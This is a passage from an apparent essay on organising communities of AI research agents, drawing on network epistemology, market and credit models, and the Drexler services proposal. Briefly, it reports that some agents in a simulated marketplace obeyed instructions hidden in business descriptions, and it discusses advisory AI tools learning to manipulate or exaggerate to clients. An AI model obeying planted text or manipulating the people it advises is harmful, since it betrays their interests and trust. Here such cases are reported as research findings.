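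A rough calculation shows how much shared training could matter. Suppose an attempt's quality has two parts. One is common to all the copies, such as a blind spot about a certain kind of problem, and the other is particular to each attempt. The common part raises or lowers every copy together, so it cannot put the best copy further ahead of the average. If it accounts for a share r of the variance, the remaining spread is √(1 − r) times the original. N copies then give the same advantage as N^√(1 − r) independent contributors:

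| Share of variance common to all copies | Independent contributors equivalent to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 50% | about 670 |
| 90% | about 18 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 |

The right value of r depends on the task. It may be low in a search for a proof, where a random early choice can decide whether an attempt succeeds. It is probably higher for thinking of research questions, since language models tend to produce similar ideas. Human communities have the same problem to some degree, because scientists trained in the same laboratory share assumptions. Copies are still useful as labour, since ten thousand of them can run ten thousand experiments even if they would think of only 18 different ones.

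Designers can make members more independent by mixing models from several developers, giving members different reading lists, tools and experimental results, and letting each keep its own memory.

A builder can test how much independence such measures bring by giving the same problems to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and recording the best score each time. In Henrich's model, every tenfold increase raises the expected best score by 2.3 times the spread of the individual part. The builder can repeat the test with a mixed group that is equally good on average. If the mixed group gains twice as much from each tenfold increase, 100 of its members would do as well as 10,000 copies.

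## Which contributors should see one another's results

In Henrich's model, letting more learners see the most skilled person always helps. But the model assumes that learners recognise the best work at once and lose nothing by copying it. In research, early results can mislead, and the best method so far may leave little room for improvement. If everyone sees every result as soon as it appears, they may all switch to the same method before anyone has properly tested the alternatives.

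### How a community can drop the better method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. The model runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist starts with a random belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability they give to the new method being better.
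2. Scientists with a belief above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
3. Everyone runs a batch of trials with the method they have chosen.
4. Everyone updates their belief by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until everyone uses the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

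Trials of the old method produce no evidence about the new one, so if everyone abandons the new method, nobody ever has a reason to go back to it.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D, and a new treatment that is in fact better. C and D believe in it enough to try it, and both get disappointing results. Such a result has a 40 per cent chance if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds start at 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. They fall to 1.29 after D's own result and to 0.86 after C's, which puts D's belief that the treatment is better below 0.5.

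| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and nobody tests the treatment again. If they don't, D still believes in the treatment and runs another batch, which may correct the error. The chance that C and D are both this unlucky is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

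### Speed against accuracy

Zollman simulated larger groups in three kinds of network, with 10,000 runs for each size. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of only two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also connected to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. With ten scientists, when the old method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, groups in a complete network settle on the better method in about 89 per cent of runs and groups in a cycle in about 97 per cent. But when groups in a complete network settle on the better method, they do so much sooner. The wheel falls between the two in speed and accuracy.

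Zollman tested every possible network of three to six scientists to check whether the wheel's problem is the person at its centre, whose unlucky batch can mislead everyone. Among the networks of six, accuracy depended mainly on density, the share of possible connections that exist, and had no relation to how unequally the connections were spread. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few connections that removing any one would have split the group. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible connections. When connections are sparse, an unlucky result misleads fewer scientists, but good results also spread more slowly.

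Limiting what scientists see helps only when the new method is better. If it is worse, every group eventually returns to the old method, and more connections just make this happen sooner.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations with other parameter values and found that sparse networks have an advantage only on hard problems. In Zollman's version, each scientist runs a batch of 1,000 trials per round. If a method works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches will have fewer than 500 successes, which counts as evidence against it. If it works 52.5 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of batches will, and a typical batch, with 525 successes, raises the odds in its favour about 150-fold. With ten scientists, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent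 of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

The cycle's advantage over the complete network grew when scientists ran smaller batches and shrank when there were more scientists. With 100 scientists, groups in a complete network chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in a cycle chose correctly in 100 per cent of runs but needed 1,977 rounds. Few research communities would accept a search about 100 times as long to eliminate a 0.88 per cent chance of error.

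Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that the remedy is odd, because it has scientists look at less data just when good data is scarce. They suggest letting everyone see all the data but keeping testing going, either by having some scientists who are stubborn or curious enough to keep trying the less promising method, or by having the community demand more evidence before it rejects anything. In related simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks did better than cycles once scientists often tried the option that looked worse.

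Human scientists have little reason to do this. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the field, describes exploration as a public good, which burdens the person who does it and benefits the whole group. In an AI community, the designer can assign the role of explorer, as with Thoma's scouts. A bounded tool can fill it by running a thousand more trials of a treatment everyone else has given up on.

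### Three studies that disagree

Zollman's scientists have only two options, while most research offers a huge number. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a search among many options with an NK landscape, a model biologists devised to study how genes interact. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. If K is zero, a searcher can improve the choices one at a time. If K is larger, some choices improve the solution only when made together.

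Suppose a laboratory can keep or replace its instrument and keep or replace its method of analysis:

| | Old analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Old instrument | 5 | 2 |
| New instrument | 3 | 8 |

A laboratory with the new instrument and the old analysis scores 3, and switching to the new analysis would raise its score to 8. But if it sees another laboratory scoring 5 with the old instrument and the old analysis, and copies it, it gets stuck, because changing either one alone would lower its score.

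In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, each group member copied the best solution among their neighbours if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried changing one choice in their own solution. On complex problems, fully connected groups improved fastest at first but ended with worse solutions than groups in which information spread slowly. On simple problems, the fully connected groups did best.

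Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in 2012, in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a hidden map for oil, and in every network each player could see where three others had drilled and what they had found. In some networks, though, news could reach the whole group in fewer steps. Groups in these efficient networks did better, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a kind of map that supposedly favours slower networks.

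An experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, published in 2016, supports connecting contributors only partly. Groups of six tried to make a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients, and successful mixtures became ingredients for later ones. As *Collective minds* describes, either all six worked together throughout, or they worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice. No fully connected group found the most complex remedies, but 58 per cent of the partly connected groups did (ASU News, *The pitfalls of knowing more*, 2016). Derex told ASU Now (2016) that people in fully connected groups copied successful solutions, which quickly made everyone's solutions alike. The pairs found different mixtures and could combine them after exchanging members.

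Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. An oil player who sees a better well can drill beside it and lose little. In the remedy task, a group that abandons one line of mixtures also loses the ingredients it would have needed later. Derex and Boyd's result is strong evidence about problems where dropping one approach means losing what later steps require, but researchers rarely know in advance whether their problem is of this kind.

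The other part comes from what people do with the results they see. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups in which members copied either the best performer they could see or the most common solution. Groups that copied the best performer did better when the network spread solutions slowly, while groups that copied the majority did better when it spread them quickly. A majority forms only after several people have arrived at the same solution, so copying it is already a cautious way to learn.

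In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) add that people can use their connections to work on a problem together. In their simulations, groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone. Sparse networks were best when members mostly copied, and dense ones when they mostly collaborated. Fully connected groups could benefit from both if they collaborated first and copied later, because by then they had good solutions to copy.

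Results from experiments with people remain mixed. Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran data science competitions, which are closer to real research than games about potions or oil. They reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) that groups with inefficient networks won every trial.

### Transient diversity

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue that one principle explains most of these results. A group finds a better solution if its members maintain a variety of solutions for longer, provided the variety eventually ends so that the group can settle on the best one. Zollman introduced the term "transient diversity" for this balance in 2010.

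On this account, a sparse network is one of many ways to delay agreement. Groups can also meet less often or start from more varied ideas. In simulations, apparent faults also helped groups do better, including mistakes in copying, reluctance to give up one's own solution, and slight distrust of outsiders. All of these make a group take longer to settle on a solution.

These methods can work badly together. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that limited information and extreme initial beliefs together make diversity "too stable" and leave a group worse off than either would alone. A builder who has already told some members to stick with their own approach should therefore be wary of also cutting connections.

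Too little contact also prevents people from combining what they know. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants according to one study, but none of its participants knew them all. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* suggests that such collective knowledge grows more easily when camps have separate knowledge and occasionally visit one another, and cites models in which an intermediate number of connections works best.

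Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that diversity helps little on easy problems and can do harm when members have conflicting interests. They explain Mason and Watts's result by noting that the people in well-connected groups kept trying different things anyway. In a later study of a similar task, people watched their neighbours to avoid repeating their searches. Smaldino and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but a theory that credits diversity whenever a group succeeds would be impossible to refute. Researchers could test the explanation by counting the solutions in use during the search and predicting the outcome from that count.

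The models also assume that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better. Researchers may disagree about this for years, and their disagreement can maintain diversity even when the structure of the network does not. It can also prevent them from ever settling on one solution.

### Networks of language models

Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, repeated Derex and Boyd's comparison with AI agents. Six copies of GPT-3.5 played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Players started with four of the game's 720 items and had 200 attempts to find as many others as they could. Either all six agents saw one another's attempts, or they worked in pairs and sometimes visited another pair for 50 steps.

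The groups with changing pairs found more items, but only when the experimenters automatically copied each new item into the inventories of all the finder's neighbours. Without this automatic copying, the two arrangements did equally well. The agents were slow to use what they saw, particularly in fully connected groups, perhaps because the prompts in those groups were longer. A single GPT-3.5 agent also explored no better than one that combined items at random. Groups of random agents showed the same advantage for changing pairs, so the experiment is better evidence about the structure of the game than about language models.

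In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed network is the right thing to design. They used the same game but replaced the network with a short program. At every step, the program reads what each agent knows and has tried, then selects which records to send to whom. A language model wrote and revised these programs over 200 rounds, and the researchers scored each one by simulating games with ten agents, each of which could take in at most 20 records per step.

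Groups that used the best program found 37 per cent more items than groups with the best standard arrangement. Some programs sent out only items that few agents had. One sent failed combinations to agents that held both ingredients and might otherwise have wasted a turn on them. Others divided the agents into specialised groups, which shared mostly among themselves at first and with other groups later. These groups resemble Derex and Boyd's pairs, but the language model did not rediscover the idea independently. The researchers had given it five standard arrangements as examples, including one in which pairs periodically visited other pairs.

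Colas and colleagues then replayed the schedules of the best programs with the same senders, recipients and timing, but chose the shared records at random. The average number of items found fell from 88 to 67, about the same as when agents shared nothing. In this game, at least, what an agent received mattered more than whom it was connected to.

The programs also worked with agents they had not been designed for. With language models (Gemini 3.0 Flash) as the agents, the advantage over standard arrangements was 16 per cent. The advantage was 17 per cent in groups of six simulated agents and 49 per cent in groups of twenty, so careful routing may matter more as a community grows and its members can read a smaller share of its output.

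But a single attempt in Little Alchemy shows whether a combination works, so the experiments leave out the unlucky results that cause the trouble in Zollman's model. The programs also need access to everything that every agent knows, which is feasible for AI systems in one organisation but not for competing laboratories.

Simulations of the potion task in *The causal role of synergy in collective problem-solving* (2025) replicate the success of small-world networks, in which most connections are local and a few reach across the group. But Colas and colleagues cite this work for the finding that how members were connected mattered less than whether they held complementary knowledge or duplicated one another's.

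### Choosing a network

A builder can start by estimating how much data it takes to tell the options apart. If success rates are near 50 per cent and the old method's rate is known, it takes roughly 1/d² trials to distinguish a difference of d from chance. That is 100 trials for a difference of ten percentage points, 1,600 for 2.5 points and a million for 0.1 points. In Zollman's model, about half of a group of ten scientists start with the new method, and together they run about 5,000 trials of it in the first round. That is more than enough to detect a difference of 2.5 points but far too few to detect 0.1, which fits what Rosenstock and colleagues found.

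The builder also needs to know whether small improvements from different starting points lead to the same solution. To find out, a few members can start from different solutions and improve them without contact. If they all end with much the same solution, copying will do little harm. Early copying is dangerous if they get stuck at different solutions, some much better than others.

| Problem | What members should see |
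|---|---|
| Differences show quickly, and separate searches end in the same place | Everything, at once |
| Differences are small or results are noisy | All the data, while some members keep testing each option until it has had an agreed number of trials |
| Separate searches end in different places | Only their own group's work, until progress within the groups slows |
| Solutions need parts from different lines of work | Their own group's work, with regular exchanges of members or results |

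A community with a short deadline may have to share everything even on a hard problem, and accept a higher risk of choosing badly.

Gomez and Lazer (2019, *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*) found in simulations that groups do best in the long run when members with similar knowledge are grouped together and members with different abilities are mixed. The builder of an AI community might therefore give each group its own reading list and include models from several developers in each.

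Members should also publish their data along with their conclusions. Zollman illustrates why with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. If the first three people all announce red, a fourth who has drawn two blue marbles and one red will reasonably announce red too, and so will everyone afterwards. The group can be wrong even when its combined draws point to the right answer. If people had announced their draws, later people could have added them up.

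A larger total budget can make any network look good. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing the group's performance by that of the best single agent with the same total budget. A ratio above 1 means working together improved performance. A builder comparing two networks should also give both the same total budget.

Even a well-chosen network can agree too early, which is easy to mistake for success because both look like consensus. The clearest warning sign is that members have abandoned an option after far fewer than 1/d² trials, where d is the smallest difference the builder cares about. Another is that a method keeps gaining users without new evidence for it, as when AI agents crowd around an early leader. A third is that members' records overlap more and more, so exchanges between groups no longer produce new combinations.

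The builder can also rerun the search from different random starts. If the community agrees quickly every time but on a different method, the outcome depends on early luck. When a full rerun takes too many resources, a small group can work on the problem without seeing the current favourite. If it finds something better, the rest of the community stopped looking too soon.

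## Choosing what to pursue without a central planner

Members who see the right results still have to decide what to work on next, and in a well-connected community they can all end up on the same few problems. A director could assign the work, but would have to know in advance which problems will turn out well. Human institutions have mostly relied on three other ways of choosing. In a market, people make whatever others will pay for. In science, credit goes to whoever discovers something first, so scientists look for problems they could be the first to solve. Scientists also review one another's papers and proposals, and their judgements determine who gets grants, jobs and space in journals.

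### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The best-known argument for markets is based on the limits of what a central planner can know. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a surplus of stock. People on the spot know these details, but the details disappear when officials add them up into statistics, so a central board cannot act on them. The people on the spot, however, know little about what is happening elsewhere.

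Hayek used tin to explain how prices coordinate people's decisions. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers that can easily switch to another material do so, which raises the price of that material, and its users economise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, although hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer.

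A research community has knowledge of this kind too. One agent may know that a data set has faulty labels, and another that a failed experiment almost worked. But Hayek's argument is weaker for science than for the tin market, because he conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone then has to choose them.

Hayek's argument may be weaker still for AI agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect many cheap, specialised agents to trade services with one another, because a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks. They also propose market rules as one layer of protection against dangerous collective behaviour. But they note that a coordinating agent could in principle communicate directly with every other agent. In a community with one owner, a central program can collect every agent's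 records, though reading and understanding them all is still difficult. Hayek's argument is stronger when the agents belong to rivals, who have reasons to withhold what they know.

### Traders that bid at random

To test whether prices work only because traders are clever, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced people with programs that bid at random. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came from a course on program trading, where the students had written trading programs and asked him to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a strategy with a single line of code.

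Six copies of the program acted as buyers and six as sellers. Each unit had a value to its buyer or a cost to its seller, which the other traders did not know. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers offered a random price between zero and their value. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and trade when a bid meets an asking price. The programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to maximise profit. They still achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as when students traded in person.

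Much of this comes from the auction's rules. A buyer who values the good highly can bid higher, and is likely to lose only when others value it nearly as much. Suppose the good costs nothing to make, one buyer values it at $100, and a large crowd of others value it at v dollars. If everyone bids a random amount up to their value and the highest bid wins, the crowd's best bid will be close to v. The first buyer then loses with probability v/100, and each loss wastes a share 1 − v/100 of the possible gain. The expected waste is (v/100)(1 − v/100), which peaks at 25 per cent when v = 50. Average efficiency is therefore at least 75 per cent, the minimum Sunder gives for auctions where bids are binding and the highest takes priority. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81 per cent.

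Later work narrowed the result. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the theoretical price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Traders with a simple form of learning behaved more like humans. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a successful replication but finds that the result depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules.

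Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converged. The standard deviation of prices within a typical trading period was 8.53 in the random simulations and 1.70 among people. They also deny that the market's rules alone produced the efficiency. Gode and Sunder called their limit on bids a budget constraint, but a budget only stops people from spending money they don't have. Their limit stopped the programs from bidding more than the good was worth to them, which no auctioneer could enforce, because auctioneers don't know what a good is worth to each buyer. Without the limit, random traders were inefficient. The programs needed no strategy, but each needed its own value for the good and a rule against trading at a loss. In research, however, nobody knows exactly what a result will be worth before it exists.

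### Known goods and new ones

Gode and Sunder also decided in advance what their random traders would buy and sell. Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, makes a larger claim for markets. It describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise remain unknown, including which things are goods at all. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes the claim that competition uses dispersed knowledge from the claim that it creates new knowledge through innovation. Gode and Sunder's experiment is evidence only that markets can use knowledge well, which they can do without producing innovations. For example, the market for carbon paper could have been perfectly efficient while more than twenty companies were turning down Chester Carlson's photocopier.

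Hayek admitted that his larger claim is hard to test. An observer who already knows the facts can check whether competition finds them, but then the answer is of little interest. If nobody knows the facts, nobody can count how many competition missed. He relied on comparing societies, and thought the history of civilisation clearly favoured those that used competition. This is weak evidence, because societies differ in many other ways. The builder of an AI community can get better evidence by running the same community several times with different selectors.

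Markets also tend to underfund basic research, as the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued around 1960. Suppose a theorem would be worth $1,000 to each of 1,000 firms and would take $200,000 of computing time to prove. It is worth $1 million in total, but once it is public, any firm can use it without paying. If the firm that proves it can collect from only 100 others, it will earn $100,000 and has no reason to start. Secrecy might help it collect more, but would stop others from building on the theorem. Arrow added that buyers cannot judge information until they have seen it, and by then they already have it.

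Prices work better in the parts of a research community that resemble a market for known goods. For example, groups of agents could bid for processor time from fixed budgets, and a group that needed it urgently could outbid one that did not. The community would still need another way to decide which groups deserve a budget.

### The republic of science

Scientists coordinate much of their work without prices. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces will fit together. If each works alone with a copy of the whole set, the team does little better than its best member. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches one section and some of the pieces, and adds a piece whenever someone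 else's move makes it possible. Under a single director, the group would work only as fast as one person.

Polanyi used the term "mutual adjustment" for how scientists coordinate without a central planner, by adjusting to one another's published results. He regarded the market as a special case, in which traders adjust to prices. He argued that if scientists could not see one another's results, they would soon exhaust the problems they had started with and find no good new ones.

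Scientists also need a common standard for deciding what to publish and fund. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge some work in neighbouring fields. An astronomer can judge some physics, a physicist some chemistry and a chemist some medicine. These overlaps form chains that connect fields whose members could not judge one another's work directly. Polanyi's criteria for a contribution were plausibility and scientific value, which encourage conformity, and originality, which encourages dissent.

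In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to transmit enormous energies to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault with the experiments but ignored them. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. He accepted that ignoring such findings sometimes suppresses original work, but considered this a risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

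An experiment that Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published in 2016 suggests that the risk is real. They randomly assigned reviewers to grant proposals, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The experiment could not establish that those proposals deserved higher scores, since novel projects may fail more often.

The jigsaw comparison leaves out the hardest part of research, because a puzzle has one finished picture and anyone can see at once whether a piece fits. A bounded tool could help a great deal under those conditions. In Zollman's simulations, where results could mislead, letting everyone see everyone else's work made groups less accurate on hard problems. Polanyi's scientists are also explorers, because they choose their own problems, looking for ones that are neither too hard nor too easy for them.

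### How credit divides scientists between programmes

A shared standard can also lead everyone to pursue the same approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to find the structure of one molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and model-building, so each sensibly chooses crystallography. The community as a whole has then divided its work badly, because it neglects a method that might have worked.

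To find a better division, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is its chance of success if n people work on it. One version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose that there are N workers, that both methods have the same k, and, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of workers for the better method is then:

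n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

The split starts at half and half and shifts only slowly towards the more promising method. If each extra worker halves the remaining shortfall, so that k = ln 2, a method twice as promising as its rival should get only half a worker more than an equal share. This changes if a method needs a critical mass of workers, because a small community that splits may leave both methods with too few.

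In a simple example, six scientists can work on two programmes, which succeed or fail independently. The better programme has a 0.8(1 − 0.5^n) chance of success if n scientists work on it, and the other has a 0.4(1 − 0.5^m) chance if m scientists do. If four scientists join the better programme and two join the other, the chances are 75 and 30 per cent. The probability that both fail is 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 82.5 per cent.

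| Scientists on the better programme | Scientists on the other | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 78.75% |
| 5 | 1 | 82% |
| 4 | 2 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 80.5% |

If every scientist backs the better programme, no one pursues the other. Kitcher suggested that ambition could correct this. Suppose a successful programme earns one unit of credit, which its members share equally. With all six scientists on the better programme, each can expect 0.7875/6, or about 0.131 units. A scientist who moves to the other programme can expect 0.2, so someone moves. A second scientist could expect 0.3/2 = 0.15 from moving and 0.775/5 = 0.155 from staying, so the scientists settle at five and one. The community's chance of success is then 82 per cent, nearly as good as with the best split, even though each scientist is pursuing credit for themselves.

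The outcome depends on how the community awards credit. Under the priority rule, only the first to make a discovery gets any. Suppose that when both programmes succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The lone scientist's expected credit falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × (0.225 + 0.775/2), or about 0.123. That is less than the 0.131 from joining the other five, so all six work on the better programme and the community's chance of success returns to 78.75 per cent.

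Michael Strevens defended the priority rule in 2003 by arguing that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. A rule that rewards only the first discovery should therefore direct people to where they are most useful. In this example, it crowds them into the favourite instead. Weisberg and Muldoon re-examined Kitcher's and Strevens's models in their project *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Two key assumptions of the models were that scientists know each programme's chances and that they know what everyone else is working on. Weisberg and Muldoon found that slightly weakening these assumptions changed the models' behaviour qualitatively.

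If everyone knew the chances, a planner would know them too and could assign four scientists to one project and two to the other. Incentives are more useful when that knowledge is spread across different people, as in Hayek's case but not in the models. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

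One such institution could be a public register of who is working on what. Copies of one AI model would need a further rule, such as choosing one at a time, because they may all make the same calculation at the same moment. If all six left the better programme for the neglected one together, the community's chance of success would fall to 39 per cent.

### Herding and early winners

Scientists also follow one another because working in a popular field is safer. Reviewers know the field, journals want papers on it, and newcomers can expect others to cite their work. Short grants add to the pressure, because researchers who must show results within a few years will prefer projects that are almost certain to produce some. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared similar American biologists under two kinds of funding. Those whose funders gave longer grants and were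 more tolerant of early failure produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. The funders had chosen whom to support, so some of the difference may have come from the scientists rather than the funding.

Past success attracts further rewards. In 1968 Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, and described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt measured the effect of a single early win by comparing young researchers who had scored just above and just below the cut-off for a Dutch grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. People so close to the cut-off were probably of similar ability, so this is strong evidence that the early win itself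 led to more funding.

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe a Research City that distributes computing time to AI researchers through competitive grants. They expect the Matthew effect to appear as soon as reputation affects funding, and they suggest, as one remedy, a lottery among proposals close to the funding line. If reviewers cannot reliably tell these proposals apart, a lottery loses little and stops a tiny difference in scores from becoming a lasting advantage. A panel of copies of one model would make herding worse, because its members would tend to favor the same proposals.

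### When speed beats quality

Language models can also favour whoever answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them about prices and services, received proposals and paid for one. Its task was to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

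When the agents started with the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal outcome. But every model strongly preferred the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. This bias usually gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a contractor in this market would gain more by replying faster than by offering better work.

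More options led to worse choices. In one restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Some of the weaker models were also misled by invented awards, or followed instructions that businesses had hidden in their descriptions.

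These models date from 2024 and 2025 and were making everyday purchases, so current models might judge research proposals better. But researchers still check for the first-proposal effect. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats overcoming it as a precondition for identifying which options a model really prefers.

Sunder's analysis of random traders helps explain how much harm this bias can do. Suppose one bidder values a good most and n others value it less. If the seller accepts the first bid, the good goes to one of the others with probability n/(n + 1), which is no better than giving it away at random. Collecting all the bids before choosing restores the high bidder's advantage. A research community can do the same by setting a deadline, shuffling the proposals and having each judge score every proposal separately. Preventing collusion among the bidders would require other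 safeguards.

### Matching the selector to the decision

A community can use different selectors for different decisions:

| Selector | What it requires | Where it works best | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Buyers who know what the good is worth to them | Processor time, storage and other known goods | Too little money for basic research |
| Credit for being first | A clear test of success, and knowledge of who is working on what | Known problems with several possible approaches | Too many people on the favourite |
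| Review by peers | Judges who understand the work and do not all think alike | Proposals whose value is still uncertain | Low scores for novel work, and repeated rewards for early winners |

Prices and credit can spread bounded tools across a set of options, but someone has to come up with the options first. Kitcher's chemists chose between two known methods. In Polanyi's account, new problems come from scientists who notice what a published result has made possible. A builder could have a bounded tool read each new result and propose follow-up questions, then send its proposals through the same review as everyone else's.

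The builder can check whether the reviewers add anything by funding some of the proposals they reject. Suppose the reviewers approve 20 of 100 proposals, and the builder picks another 10 at random from the other 80. If other members later build on the random projects as often as on the approved ones, the reviewers have done no better than a lottery. The members should not know which projects the reviewers approved, because knowing could affect which results they use. With only ten random projects, the builder could detect only a very large difference, so the comparison would have to be repeated over many rounds.

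## Bounded AI tools with people choosing among the results

Bounded tools can propose follow-up questions, run experiments and check proofs. If they did nearly all the work of research, people could focus on choosing which questions to pursue and which results to keep. One proposal for this would divide research among many specialised services, and another would rely on a single, very knowledgeable tool that has no goals. If either works, a research community may not need AI explorers.

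### Research as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power. A good translator might need to know history, chemistry and engineering, but its task ends with the translated text. Drexler argues that research also breaks down into limited tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, building models and comparing proposals. Developers could automate these one by one. Some services would design better AI systems, so the technology could keep improving even if no system ever rewrote itself. The proposal includes agents, but only as products for particular jobs.

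In engineering design, the work might go like this:

1. One service discusses the client's wishes and writes an informal description.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification.
3. A third generates designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again.
4. A shared library keeps useful designs for later projects.
5. Further services screen the best designs and compare them with rivals, and people decide what to build.

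The people in the last step see only designs that scored well in the third step. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore also selects designs, and may reject more of them than everyone else combined.

Tools that advise people could also learn to manipulate them. Suppose plan A is worth 10 points but the client has only a 30 per cent chance of accepting it, while plan B is worth 6 points and has a 90 per cent chance. An adviser trained to produce results would score A at 3 points and B at 5.4, so it would recommend B or exaggerate A's benefits. Drexler suggests training the adviser on how good each plan would be if the client accepted it. It would then score the plans at 10 and 6, and exaggerating would not raise its score. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose advice is merely appealing. Builders can reduce this pressure by judging tools on how well accepted proposals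 turn out rather than on how often people accept their proposals.

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to how institutions already carry out large projects. Several AI models propose competing plans, people choose among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems carry out the parts. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and decisions about where to search, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". So even the strongest version of the proposal describes an open-ended community that includes people.

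### An AI that explains and predicts

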